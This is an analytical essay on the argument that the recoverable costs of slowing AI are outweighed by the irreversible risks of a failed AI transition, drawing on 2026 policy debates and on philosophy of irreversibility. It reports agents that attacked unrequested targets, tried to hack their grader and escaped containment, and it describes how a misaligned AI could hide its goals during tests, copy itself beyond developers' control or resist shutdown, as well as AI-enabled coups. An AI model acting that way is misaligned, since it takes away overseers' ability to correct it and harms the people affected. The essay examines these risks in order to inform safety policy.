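# The Irreversibility Asymmetry in the Debate over Slowing AI

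## The argument and the dispute it belongs to

The irreversibility asymmetry is an argument about how fast to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It concerns the AI transition, the period in which AI systems come to exceed human ability and take over much of the world's work and decisions. Proponents claim that the world can later recover most of what it loses by delaying AI, while a badly handled transition may do permanent damage. They conclude that some delay is worth the loss.

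A transition could fail through misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Work on preventing this is called alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a recent incident involving its competitor OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. A swarm of AI agents launched cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that had nothing to do with their task. They also tried to hack the grader that evaluated their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that a more capable swarm could have caused a catastrophe even if its aims were no worse.

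A transition could also fail even if the machines obeyed perfectly. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse. If AI does that work, a government, a company or a faction inside either could gain power over everyone else with hardly anyone's cooperation, and could then be very hard to remove. Writers on the subject call this the concentration of power through AI.

### Pacing, pausing and giving up

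"Slowing AI" covers several different policies. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping. A pause is a halt, intended to be temporary, to some or all frontier development (work on the most capable models). Permanent relinquishment is an outcome in which nobody ever builds advanced AI. A society could choose this outcome, but it could also reach it unintentionally through a pause that never ends, so the possibility keeps coming up in arguments about pauses.

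In the autumn of 2026 the heads of the leading companies themselves began to argue for slowing down. Amodei's September essay gave two reasons, the OpenAI incident and recursive self-improvement, which is the use of AI systems to build the next generation of them. He wrote that recursive self-improvement had made progress drastically faster since roughly that summer. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had acknowledged in a blog post that it did not yet know how to get safely to full self-improvement with aligned systems.

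Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators access like that of employees, so they could check whether it kept its commitments. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Pacing, as he described it, means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models and that third parties confirm they have done so. He was explicit that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

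*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), his second essay, published on 30 November, turned the plan into principles for legislation. The most concrete is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic would begin by itself with an experimental 14 days. Amodei opposed going further and called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build the technology first and that its benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he added, it would stop.

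In the same week, on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, called on AI labs to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). This too is pacing, since development continues as long as the safeguards keep up. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested industry-wide limits on AI development (Stanciuc, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, 2026). He wanted to define them by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

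Critics on the cautious side found all this too weak, and some estimated how much delay it would produce. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that models how AI development might unfold. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day period, kept up throughout, would postpone them by two weeks and four weeks respectively. These are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland generously assumes that the longer period starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. He thinks a delay of many years is necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time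 to seek an international agreement. If China's leadership proved determined to race regardless, he would resume, as slowly as possible without losing.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström made a rougher calculation. He supposed that six more generations of models separate the present from the point at which Anthropic can no longer stop its own AI. A 14-day wait for each generation would then add 84 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow from 90 km/h to 85. He responds, "You need to stop the car!", and wants companies to follow this advice whether or not their competitors do.

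That last demand is called "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", or SURA, and it divides people who otherwise agree. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote against it in the autumn but still supports a global pause, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends an intermediate position, a conditional pause in which one company stops training frontier models, moves its staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if its example does not lead others to pause.

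Opponents of slowing object that delay costs medicine and economic growth that people alive now need. They add that rivals would catch up with whoever slowed down, and that the world would go without AI systems that could defend it against careless or malicious ones. The fear of losing a race is an old one. The researcher Katja Grace was already answering it in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, gives it a twist that bears on safety: a company can afford costly precautions only while it has a lead, so if the leaders paused and the others caught up, everyone would take greater risks. (The AI company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he writes that his views are independent of the sponsorship.)

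### The reply, and what it needs

People who use the asymmetry to answer these objections can accept that delay has drawbacks. In *Stop!*, a plea to people who build frontier AI, Geoff Ralston (2026) grants that "there may be short-term economic pain" but argues that losing control over AI would be worse: "If we lose control, we may never recover it."

Grace makes the comparison more sharply in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), writing that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than making sure that nobody stops AI too much. She calls the stakes of over-regulation "minuscule" beside those of under-regulation. Some people accept regulation in general but fear bad regulation. She thinks rules that miss their aim will very often just slow AI down unintentionally, so their harm is also minuscule by comparison. She also thinks a world that stopped AI would be unlikely to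 stay stopped for an extremely long time.

Grace describes these points as very quickly written and calls the difference in stakes an obvious fact, so she does not argue for it at length. Her remark about bad rules seems too hasty. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, favours restraint, yet he lists ways it could do net harm in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). An international regime could concentrate power and centralise AI development. Restraint could cede ground to authoritarian states. Clumsy restraint could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer, or let unused progress build up and then hit a society that has not adapted to it. Most of these harms go beyond lost time, and a regime that concentrated power might cause one of the failures that the delay was meant to prevent.

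Put in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The costs of delaying AI are mostly recoverable.
2. A failed AI transition may be irreversible.
3. Waiting lowers the risk of failure, or teaches something that people can use to lower it.
4. The choice to proceed stays open during the wait.
5. Therefore, a moderate delay is worth its cost.

Short statements of the asymmetry usually contain only the first two premises, and the conclusion does not follow from those. Suppose that the transition has a 10% chance of failing irreversibly whether it happens now or five years from now, and that all the losses from delay are recoverable. Waiting five years would then cause those losses without reducing the risk.

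A little notation makes the gap visible. Let *p* be the chance of an irreversible failure without the delay and *p′* the chance of one with it. Let *L* be the loss if the transition fails and *C* the cost of the delay. Someone who weighs losses by their probability will want the delay when

(*p* − *p′*) × *L* > *C*.

Under the first premise *C* is modest, and under the second *L* is enormous. But *L* is multiplied by the difference between the two chances, which the third premise addresses. If that difference is zero, the size of *L* does not matter. If it is negative, because less careful developers have taken the lead in the meantime, a larger *L* makes the delay look worse.

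The fourth premise matters because a delay could become permanent. If *q* is the chance that the delay turns into permanent relinquishment, and *M* is the loss in that case, the right-hand side becomes *C* + *q* × *M*. If *L* is enormous because a good future with advanced AI would be so valuable, then *M* is enormous too. If the two losses are equal, a pause that cuts the chance of failure from 10% to 7% but has a 3% chance of never ending achieves nothing, even before counting its ordinary costs. Some people deny this premise, including wolajacy (2026), who expects in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that a pause would probably bring on an AI winter, a long slump in AI investment, from which the field would struggle to restart. The plans of Lifland and Irving, which state conditions for resuming, are partly attempts to make the premise true.

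### A sceptic's version

Matthew Barnett, who argues for accelerating AI, has restated the reasoning more than once in order to reject it. In February 2024, in the forum thread *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, he listed guesses at why so few effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, shared his view. One guess was that they believed delaying a large change preserves option value, the value of keeping a choice open. A commenter, emre kaplan, replied that AI will very likely bring irreversible change and that people are still learning about AI as they study it, so time to think before training the most powerful systems should make a bad permanent outcome less likely. Barnett answered that every action is in a sense irreversible, and large changes only more so. He asked whether the argument came down to "we should generally delay large changes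 to the world, to preserve option value", which he thought would also have been a reason to delay the industrial revolution.

The restatement omits Kaplan's third premise, that study is still producing knowledge about this particular change. Without that premise, the argument does become a general preference for delaying large changes.

Barnett's later essay, *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), addresses that premise directly. He would accept a one-year delay if it lowered the probability of human extinction by ten percentage points. He would refuse a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point, because he estimates that nearly a billion people would die in that decade whom faster medical progress might have saved. The first delay reduces the risk a hundred times as much per year as the second, and his break-even point lies somewhere between them. He therefore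 accepts the form of the argument but thinks real delays would reduce the risk very little. He argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely and corrected what went wrong, and that a halt would mostly interrupt that process.

His refusal also depends on how he values the loss. Kaplan had thought a gain of two percentage points well worth a ten-year delay, which is only twice the rate that Barnett turns down. Kaplan, however, was counting the chance of a "utopia" over a mediocre future, not the chance of survival. In Barnett's view, AI systems that destroyed humanity would presumably go on to build a civilisation of their own, so he counts their victory as a disaster for the eight billion people now alive, but not as the loss of everything that might have come after them. Someone who counts the long future in full has a far larger *L*, and can accept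 a long delay for a small reduction in risk.

Carlsmith's conclusion is more cautious than that of the numbered argument. He thinks the case is especially strong for "building the brakes", by which he means having the option of restraint in case stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. One can accept this without believing that restraint is needed now.

The case for slowing AI now depends heavily on what "moderate" means. The world could clearly recover from a 14-day pause and resume development afterwards, but by Häggström's and Lifland's figures, such a pause gains so little time that it can hardly lower the risk much. People could learn far more in the many years that Lifland asks for, but more lives would be lost and more growth forgone, and there would be more time for the pause to become permanent.

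## What it means for an outcome to be irreversible

In one sense every act is irreversible, because nobody can change the past. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that someone who spends an afternoon playing tennis never gets that afternoon back. His example of a delayed oil project in Alaska is closer to the dispute over AI. If a government delays the project by five years, people go without that oil in the years when they would have had it, and no later drilling changes this. If "irreversible" meant only this, a delayed AI transition would be as irreversible as a failed one, and there would be no asymmetry between them.

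The word is equally useless if it excludes any damage that people could in principle repair with unlimited time, energy and money, because almost nothing would then count as irreversible. In *Irreversible loss*, the political philosopher Kai Spiekermann (2022) answers the charge that the notion is empty by offering a narrower conception of it.

The more narrowly an act is described, the more irreversible it appears. Sunstein notes that if a government builds a highway in May, nobody will do anything else with that land in May, but a later government can still remove the highway. Both sides of the AI debate can exploit this. An opponent of delay can describe the losses from it narrowly, as this year's patients and this year's output, while a supporter can describe the same losses broadly, as a temporary departure from a growth path that the world will rejoin. A fair comparison has to describe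 the delay and the failed transition at the same level of detail.

Scientists often use the word "irreversible" without defining it. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, reviewed 91 articles in which one of the two concepts is used substantively and found that 74.7% gave no definition. They conclude that "irreversible" has become a "thick" concept in this field, meaning that it describes a change and also tends to condemn it. J.B. Ruhl (2007), in *More on Irreversibility and its Importance*, objects to the condemnation because irreversibility is neither good nor bad in itself. For example, a child who has learned to read cannot decide to unlearn it, but people don't consider that bad.

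The philosopher Neil Manson, who has examined how writers on precaution use the term, distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of irreversibility in *The Concept of Irreversibility* (2007). He asks what each sense applies to and whether it is purely descriptive or partly evaluative. The thermodynamic sense is too broad to be useful here, because no large-scale physical process is completely reversible. In economics, an irreversible investment is a sunk cost, such as money spent on advertising, which the firm cannot recover. In medicine, calling an injury irreversible means, roughly, that no available treatment will restore the patient's health. People who fear an irreversible AI failure mostly seem to have something like the medical sense in mind.

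### Why people may be unable to undo something

Some outcomes are physically impossible to reverse. Nobody can revive the dead or recover the text of a manuscript whose only copy burned. But what is impossible depends partly on technology. Extinction is the standard example of a final loss, yet Buhr and colleagues mention that some people claim "de-extinction" techniques could overcome it.

More often people could undo the change, but it would take too much effort. Ruhl calls this "high-resistance irreversibility," in which restoring a system, if anyone could work out how, may take more effort than a society can manage. One reason is hysteresis, which means that removing the cause of a change does not reverse it. An ecosystem that has passed a tipping point may recover only after the pressure on it falls far below the old level.

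A reversal may also be possible and affordable, but nobody with the power to carry it out wants to. US law requires agencies to study a project's environmental effects before committing to it. In a 1989 case under this law, which Sunstein discusses, Judge Stephen Breyer argued that officials are less likely to tear down a nearly completed project than one that has just started. A study that arrives late may therefore change nothing, even if it finds serious harm. The situation is worse when the people who could reverse a change profit from it and the people it harms have no power. Extinction and lock-in are the extreme cases, because they leave nobody, or nobody with any power, to attempt a reversal.

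Finally, people can sometimes compensate for a loss they cannot undo. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) calls a loss irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier state or if the available remedies are not enough. American courts consider whether a loss is irreparable when someone asks them to stop an action in advance instead of awarding damages afterwards. The Supreme Court held in 1987 that money can seldom adequately remedy environmental injury, but refused to presume irreparable harm in every environmental case.

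### Lost flexibility and unique losses

Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, reduces the notion to two conceptions. The first, from economics, is that an irreversible step is bad because it takes away flexibility, since people will know more later but will no longer be able to act on it. The second, from environmental ethics, is that a loss is irreversible when it destroys something unique that neither money nor any other good can really replace. In his 2008 essay, he says the first conception fits climate change best, while the second fits the extinction of a species.

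Something unique can still have finite value. People spend only a limited amount to protect an endangered species, and they do not give up everything to keep a friendship. Uniqueness is therefore a reason not to treat a loss like any other, but it does not determine how much precaution to take.

In the AI dispute, the two conceptions of irreversibility can support opposite sides. If, during a pause, a patient dies of a disease that AI-assisted medicine would have cured, the world loses someone unique, but its later choices about AI are almost unchanged. If a small group takes permanent control and keeps everyone fed and healthy, it might destroy little that is unique, but humanity would lose nearly all its flexibility. Both sides can truthfully call the outcome they fear irreversible while meaning different things by it.

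### Severity, permanence and irreplaceability

An irreversible loss need not be serious; Sunstein gives the example of losing a wisdom tooth. Spiekermann (2019), in *Irreversible Losses*, compares the loss of the Great Barrier Reef with the filling-in of a local pond, which might be just as irreversible but worries people far less. Severe harm can also be reversible, as when a deep recession causes great hardship but the economy then returns to its earlier path. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) proposes separate precautionary principles for irreversible harm and catastrophic harm. His later essay considers the rival view that irreversibility only amplifies severity, so that permanent damage is simply more damage. That view explains why people don't worry about losing wisdom teeth, but it leaves out the loss of flexibility, which depends on what people might still learn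 as well as on the size of the harm.

An outcome is irreversible if no one can end it, whether or not it is permanent. Once swallowed, a drug with no antidote has irreversible effects in this sense, even though they may wear off by morning. An outcome can also be permanent without being irreversible. A country may drive on the right forever even though it could switch at any time. Similarly, a pause in AI development could become permanent because people never chose to end it, even though they could.

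Irreplaceability is a property of the thing lost. An irreplaceable painting may be stolen and later returned to the museum, in which case the loss was reversible. A smashed mass-produced teacup is gone for good, but another will do just as well. Whether a replacement will do depends on what people valued. The economist Aviel Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, distinguishes valuing a thing for its strict identity from valuing it for its functional performance. If the teacup had belonged to a grandmother, its owner might have cared about that particular cup.

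### A working definition

Verbruggen treats reversibility as a matter of degree, running from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with complete irreversibility at the far end. Where a change falls on this scale depends on how long its effects last, what it would cost to revoke them, and how far something else could substitute for what people lost. Once it is settled what counts as a substitute, an action's revocability can be measured by the cost of revoking it, which changes over time.

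A claim of irreversibility also needs a time span, as two definitions from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) show. Its fifth assessment report defined a changed state as irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the change itself took. The sixth requires recovery to take substantially longer than "the time scale of interest". A forest that loggers clear in a week and that grows back in eighty years easily meets the first definition, but it doesn't meet the second if the period of interest is several centuries. Both definitions count only natural recovery. For social changes, deliberate repair has to count too, so it matters who would do the repairing.

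These points suggest a definition with three blanks to fill in:

*An outcome is irreversible for an agent, over a given time span and up to a given cost, if the agent could not restore what mattered about the earlier state within that time and at that cost.*

Let *c*(*A*, *T*) be the lowest cost at which agent *A* could achieve the restoration within time *T*. The outcome is irreversible for *A* at cost limit *K* if *c*(*A*, *T*) > *K*. When a reversal is physically impossible, *c* is infinite for every agent. When a reversal is possible but expensive, *c* is finite, and whether the outcome is irreversible depends on *K*. If people want a reversal but lack the power to bring it about, *c* may be infinite for them and low for their rulers. Compensation without restoration does not lower *c* unless it supplies what mattered.

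It is hard to define when people "could" reverse an outcome. One person who refuses to undo something is still able to. The difference between refusing and being unable is less clear for a large group, because a group whose members cannot agree may be unable to act even though each of them is free to. An outcome that removes the wish to reverse it, for instance by indoctrinating everyone, should probably count as irreversible too, since it prevents correction as surely as force would.

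### How the verdict changes with the agent

If loggers fell an ancient forest, no one alive today will see it again. Humanity might get it back over a thousand years, if what people value is timber, shade and a habitat for most of the old species. *Ecological restoration is impossible*, published by the Ecological Society of America, argues that even this would not be restoration, because people put back some functions or species but never the ecosystem itself. The philosopher Eric Katz (2018), in *Replacement and irreversibility*, likewise objects that restoration substitutes new individuals for the old ones. For anyone who values the forest's identity and history, then, a longer time span doesn't make the loss reversible.

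A dam looks easier to reverse, since engineers can demolish it. A farmer whose valley lies under the reservoir cannot have this done, but a government often could. Very large dams can be harder to reverse. Doorn (2025), in *Assessing risk management interventions from the perspective of intergenerational justice*, examines a proposal to close off the North Sea with two dams, one between France and England and one between Scotland and Norway. They would protect more than 25 million people from rising seas and gradually turn the North Sea into a freshwater lake. The generation that built them could abandon the work halfway and lose mostly money. Once the ocean outside had risen, their descendants could not remove the dams without flooding the land behind them. Reversing the decision would therefore do more damage as time passed, and the damage would fall on people who had no part in making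 it.

A death is irreversible for practically any agent. The person's family, generation and species cannot bring them back. Katz illustrates this with the Book of Job, in which God gives Job new children after his first ones die. Katz argues that not even God can replace what was destroyed. Humanity recovers from deaths in the sense that its population and institutions continue, but this is the recovery of a function. Deaths during a delay are "recoverable" only in this sense, which leaves out the people who died.

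A lost year of growth is harder to classify, because "recovering" it can mean several things. Suppose an economy growing at 2% a year stands still for one year and then resumes its old rate. It reaches every level of wealth a year late, and at any later date it is about 2% smaller than it would have been. To rejoin its former path, it would have to grow faster for a while, for example at 2.2% for ten years. Even then, people would not get back the income they went without in the meantime. The gap would be barely noticeable after three centuries, and a generation could make up much of it, but someone who was eighty when the year was lost may never benefit from the recovery.

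No single citizen can undo a constitution that forbids its own amendment. A determined generation could still overthrow it, but doing so would break legal continuity and might involve bloodshed. Over many centuries it is likely to fall, because such a clause has force only while officials and soldiers uphold it. That likelihood might be very different if machines enforced it instead. Its drafters may well have wanted it to be irreversible. Sunstein points out that people sometimes make sacrifices to get rid of flexibility because they do not trust their own later choices, as when Ulysses had himself tied to the mast.

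### Why irreversibility matters to a decision

Irreversibility is a separate consideration because people make mistakes that they can often correct, and an irreversible step prevents them from doing so. Someone who knew exactly what would follow from each option would only need to compare how good or bad the results were and how long they lasted.

Suppose a policy has a one in ten chance of being a mistake, and the mistake would do one unit of harm a year. If people notice it after five years and undo it, and undoing it does two more units of harm, the expected harm is 0.1 × (5 + 2) = 0.7 units. If they cannot undo it and it lasts a century, the expected harm is 0.1 × 100 = 10 units. The chance of error and the yearly harm are the same in both cases.

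The mistake may also be about values. Spiekermann argues that nobody knows what distant generations will choose as a good life, so an irreversible loss may deprive them of something they would have valued more than the present generation does. The environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston, whom Buhr and colleagues quote, advised against disturbing an ecosystem in ways that would prevent people from restoring it "if we later wish". That wish could come from a change in values as well as from new facts.

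However, being able to reverse a decision helps little if nobody discovers the error. In the example above, if people had taken a hundred years to notice the mistake, the reversible policy would have done as much harm as the irreversible one.

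## Whether a failed AI transition could be undone

The second premise of the asymmetry, that a failed AI transition may be irreversible, covers several different failures. Carlsmith writes of scenarios in which the human species is "killed or disempowered". Extinction would be permanent, but whether people could recover from losing power depends on who or what took it and on how much they could still do for themselves.

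The premise also combines two claims, that nobody could undo the outcome and that the outcome would be extremely bad. Some critics deny the first, and others deny only the second. Showing that an AI-run world would be tolerable reduces *L*, the loss from a failed transition, but does not show that anyone could undo the outcome.

### Extinction and what might follow it

If humans went extinct, a machine civilisation with stored human genomes might one day produce new humans, but only if it wanted to. Even then, the people who had died would not come back.

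But misaligned AI might not kill everyone. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when to launch superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He grants that it is "far from certain" that a misaligned superintelligence would kill all humans. He argues that people could therefore accept a higher chance of misalignment than of extinction. On his assumptions, the acceptable chance of misalignment might be as high as 100%.

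If misaligned AI has a 20% chance of taking over and would kill everyone in half of those cases, the chance of extinction is 10%, but the chance that humans permanently lose control is still 20%. The survivors might live long and comfortable lives without being able to change anything important about their situation. Bostrom's point therefore reduces the average harm from a failed transition but does not make the failure easier to reverse.

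The same is true of Barnett's claim that AI systems which destroyed humanity would probably build a civilisation afterwards. That civilisation might contain thought, enjoyment and discovery, and someone who values these things wherever they occur has no reason to count it as worthless. If it were worth 80% of a good human future, then on an impersonal view, which also counts people who may exist later, *L* would be only a fifth as large as if it were worth nothing.

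Nobody knows whether the 80% figure is close to right. AI systems might suffer, or might have no experiences at all. If developers have failed to give them the intended goals, there is no particular reason to expect their actual goals to be good for anyone. A defender of Barnett could reply that humans do not reliably pursue the good either, and that with so little evidence about the future values of AI, assuming they will be worse than human values is as arbitrary as assuming they will be better.

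Even if the evidence were perfectly balanced, wrongly keeping power from AI systems would be easier to correct than wrongly giving it to them. People who remain in control can hand over power later if AI systems turn out to have better values, but they could not take it back from systems with worse ones. This argument assumes that people would stay open to changing their minds. If they used their control to fix present human values forever, they would also prevent any later correction.

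### How people could lose the ability to correct AI

People usually fix a faulty computer program by stopping it and repairing it. A sufficiently capable AI system with the wrong goals might prevent this. It would probably achieve less of what it was pursuing over the long term if someone switched it off or changed its goals. If it could foresee a correction, it would have a reason to avoid one, even if it were not hostile and did not fear death. It could hide its wrong goals by behaving well during tests, copy itself to computers that its developers do not control, or become so useful to powerful people that they protected it.

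People might also keep a working off switch but be unwilling to use it because of the economic damage. As firms, hospitals and government offices rely more on AI, they abandon their older ways of working, and the people who knew how to do the work retire. Suppose that withdrawing AI from a country's economy would cost 1% of a year's output now, and that this cost doubles every year. After six years it would be 64%. At some point the cost would be more than the country was willing to bear, even though nobody had decided to make withdrawal impossible. Military dependence could be worse, because a state that gave up AI while its rivals kept it might not survive long enough to rebuild its old forces.

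Dependence is not a failure in itself. Large cities would run out of food without electricity and lorries, and people do not regard their electrification as a catastrophe. Dependence on AI is dangerous if the systems turn out to be misaligned, because people may discover the problem only after they can no longer stop using them.

The most worrying possibility is that people won't notice when they lose the chance to undo a failed AI transition. The point of no return, after which nobody can prevent an outcome, can come long before the outcome itself. With rabies, for example, vaccination soon after a bite nearly always prevents the disease, but the patient feels well the whole time that treatment would work. Once symptoms appear, often weeks or months after the bite, the patient almost always dies.

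One point of no return could come during recursive self-improvement. Human researchers might still formally approve each new model, but rely on simplified explanations, written by AI systems, of how it works, and so no longer be able to judge what they were approving. Another could come when an army can no longer fight without AI systems that its officers do not understand. The systems might seize power years later, or never do so because they already had what they needed.

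This idea is hard to test. If people can pass the point of no return without any visible sign, years of peaceful AI use are only weak evidence that they haven't, and a critic can fairly ask what evidence would count against the worry. Those who take it seriously could answer by proposing drills. A government could switch off an important AI service for a week to see whether its staff can do the work. A company could ask researchers to explain a new model's behaviour without help from AI. Success would not rule out hidden misalignment, but it would show that people still had some ability to act if they found it.

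### What the incidents of 2026 show

The agent incidents of 2026 are the most direct evidence so far on whether people can stop AI systems that exceed their limits. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity tests on models whose safeguards it had reduced to measure their capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Amodei writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The companies contained these incidents.

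OpenAI can also stop its models quickly. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every job in the company's research infrastructure in which a model produces output. The system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause it. If the system itself breaks down, the models stop instead of running unsupervised.

That safeguard helps, but it covers only part of the problem. The 35 seconds start when someone decides to intervene, so they exclude the time it takes to notice a problem. The system covers OpenAI's own research infrastructure and could not stop a copy of a model running on someone else's computers. In the Hugging Face incident, the models had already broken into another company's systems. Stopping a model also does not undo what it has done. If it has stolen passwords, for example, someone still has to find out which ones and replace them.

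The incidents show that people can stop current systems even after attempts to isolate them have failed. People who fear an irreversible loss of control would have expected that too, because they worry about future systems that can prevent their own shutdown, so the recovery does little to settle the disagreement. The escape is perhaps more informative, since the models got past barriers that their developers had built specifically to contain them.

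Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a swarm like the one in the Hugging Face incident could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers that keeps working even as their owners try to clean them. The botnet would have no central switch, and stopping individual agents might not end the attack, since by his account agents in the original swarm sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. He puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, which is less than 1% of a year's world output, and the world could recover from it. The damage he forecasts would therefore be severe and hard to stop, but irreversible damage would require even more capable systems.

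### A small group in permanent control

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how a very small group, or even one person, could seize a country with AI that does exactly what they tell it to. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him instead of to the law. The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that pass every security test and then turn on the government after its army has adopted them. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use those systems' superior planning, persuasion and weapons design to gain power step by step.

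Coups have failed when soldiers refused to take part. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, but the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. With an army of obedient machines, the plotters would not have needed the soldiers' cooperation.

Tyrannies have also ended because their rulers died. Francisco Franco chose Juan Carlos as his successor, and Juan Carlos helped turn Spain into a democracy within about three years of Franco's death. A regime can change even when the succession is orderly, because each generation of officials understands the regime's principles a little differently. Mikhail Gorbachev rose through the Communist Party and then loosened its hold on the Soviet Union.

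In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any intellectual work a human can, could remove these causes of change as well. The result would be lock-in, a state in which rulers, values or institutions become extremely hard to change for a very long time. AI systems do not age, and an institution made up of them could store a detailed record of its founders' values, or even an AI system that fully understood those values, and consult it whenever a question arose. If later systems began to drift from those values, the institution could compare them with the original and restore them.

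Digital records can last because their keepers can make copies and compare them. Suppose each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of becoming corrupted between two checks. A single copy then has a 63% chance of becoming corrupted over 1,000 checks. If the keepers hold seven copies and correct any that disagree with the majority, the record is lost only when at least four copies fail between the same two checks. The chance of that is about 35 × (1/1,000)⁴ at any one check and roughly one in 30 million over 1,000 checks. A few more copies would reduce it further. This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, which would not be true of sabotage or a shared software error.

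Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think such an institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. A dictator who used AI to control only one country might still lose a war or fall behind economically. Even if his subjects could not undo his rule, it would be irreversible for humanity only if he conquered everyone else or all the major powers came under similar rule.

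Regimes that seemed permanent have repeatedly fallen, which is a direct objection to the claim of irreversibility. But most of them fell through defections, deaths, changes of mind or pressure from abroad, and the argument for lock-in is that AI could remove these causes. The historical record is therefore much better evidence about governments staffed by humans than about governments staffed by obedient machines. It still gives a reason for modesty, because people who predicted that a regime would last forever often failed to foresee what would end it, and a government run by AI might also have weaknesses that nobody has thought of yet.

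Permanence is also a demanding standard. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has a 37% chance of surviving a century but only a 0.004% chance of surviving a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, its yearly chance of falling would have to be below about one in 1.4 million. Redundant copies and loyal machines might achieve this, but one persistent flaw would be enough to bring the regime down much sooner. A tyranny that lasted two centuries would be horrific, and its victims would never recover, but humanity as a whole would.

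In *Weak point in “most important century”*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky called lock-in a weak point in his argument that this century may be the most important in history. He described his treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that it rested on no in-depth technical report, although he linked to informal notes by Riedel. The later *AGI and Lock-in* fills much of that gap. It mainly argues that extreme lock-in would be technically feasible, which leaves open how likely anyone is to attempt it and succeed.

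Permanent rule by a small group requires AI that reliably does what the group wants, so better alignment could reduce the danger from misaligned AI while increasing the danger of such rule. If the alignment was imperfect, the group might lose power to its own AI. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that anyone who tries to seize power with AI makes a takeover by misaligned AI much easier, because the plotters have to trust their systems and cannot easily use other people to keep those systems in check.

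### Influence lost in small steps

People could lose control even if no person or AI system tried to seize it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts from the fact that societies serve human interests partly because they need humans. People have influence through their votes and purchases, but also because governments and companies depend on their work. A state funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its workers educated, healthy and reasonably content. If AI systems do the work and the state taxes AI companies instead, that reason becomes much weaker, even though every citizen can still vote.

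As AI replaces people in different parts of society, the changes can reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to lobby for rules that favour further replacement. AI systems can produce more and more of the news, entertainment and companionship that shape people's opinions, so people may come to accept the change or even welcome it. In the past, citizens could strike or, as a last resort, revolt if their government ignored them. A strike does nothing if the economy does not need the strikers, and a revolt has little chance against automated security forces. Kulveit and colleagues call the resulting loss of influence "effectively irreversible" and count it as an existential catastrophe, a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

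Slow change might seem to offer many chances to correct mistakes, because people could look at the result of each small step and reverse it if they disliked it. Bostrom notes that superintelligence may come from a continuous process in which people improve AI, use it and build it into the economy, rather than from a single launch. He models a single launch for simplicity and expects his main points to carry over.

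A single step can often be reversed. A hospital that replaces its radiologists with AI can hire them back the following year. Twenty years later, there may be no radiologists to hire and nobody to train new ones. Competition also makes reversal harder. A company that returned to human staff might lose its customers to companies that did not, so each company could find reversal ruinous even if all of them would prefer to reverse together. The possibility of correction therefore weakens the claim of irreversibility for early, isolated changes, but much less for a long series of changes that depend on one another.

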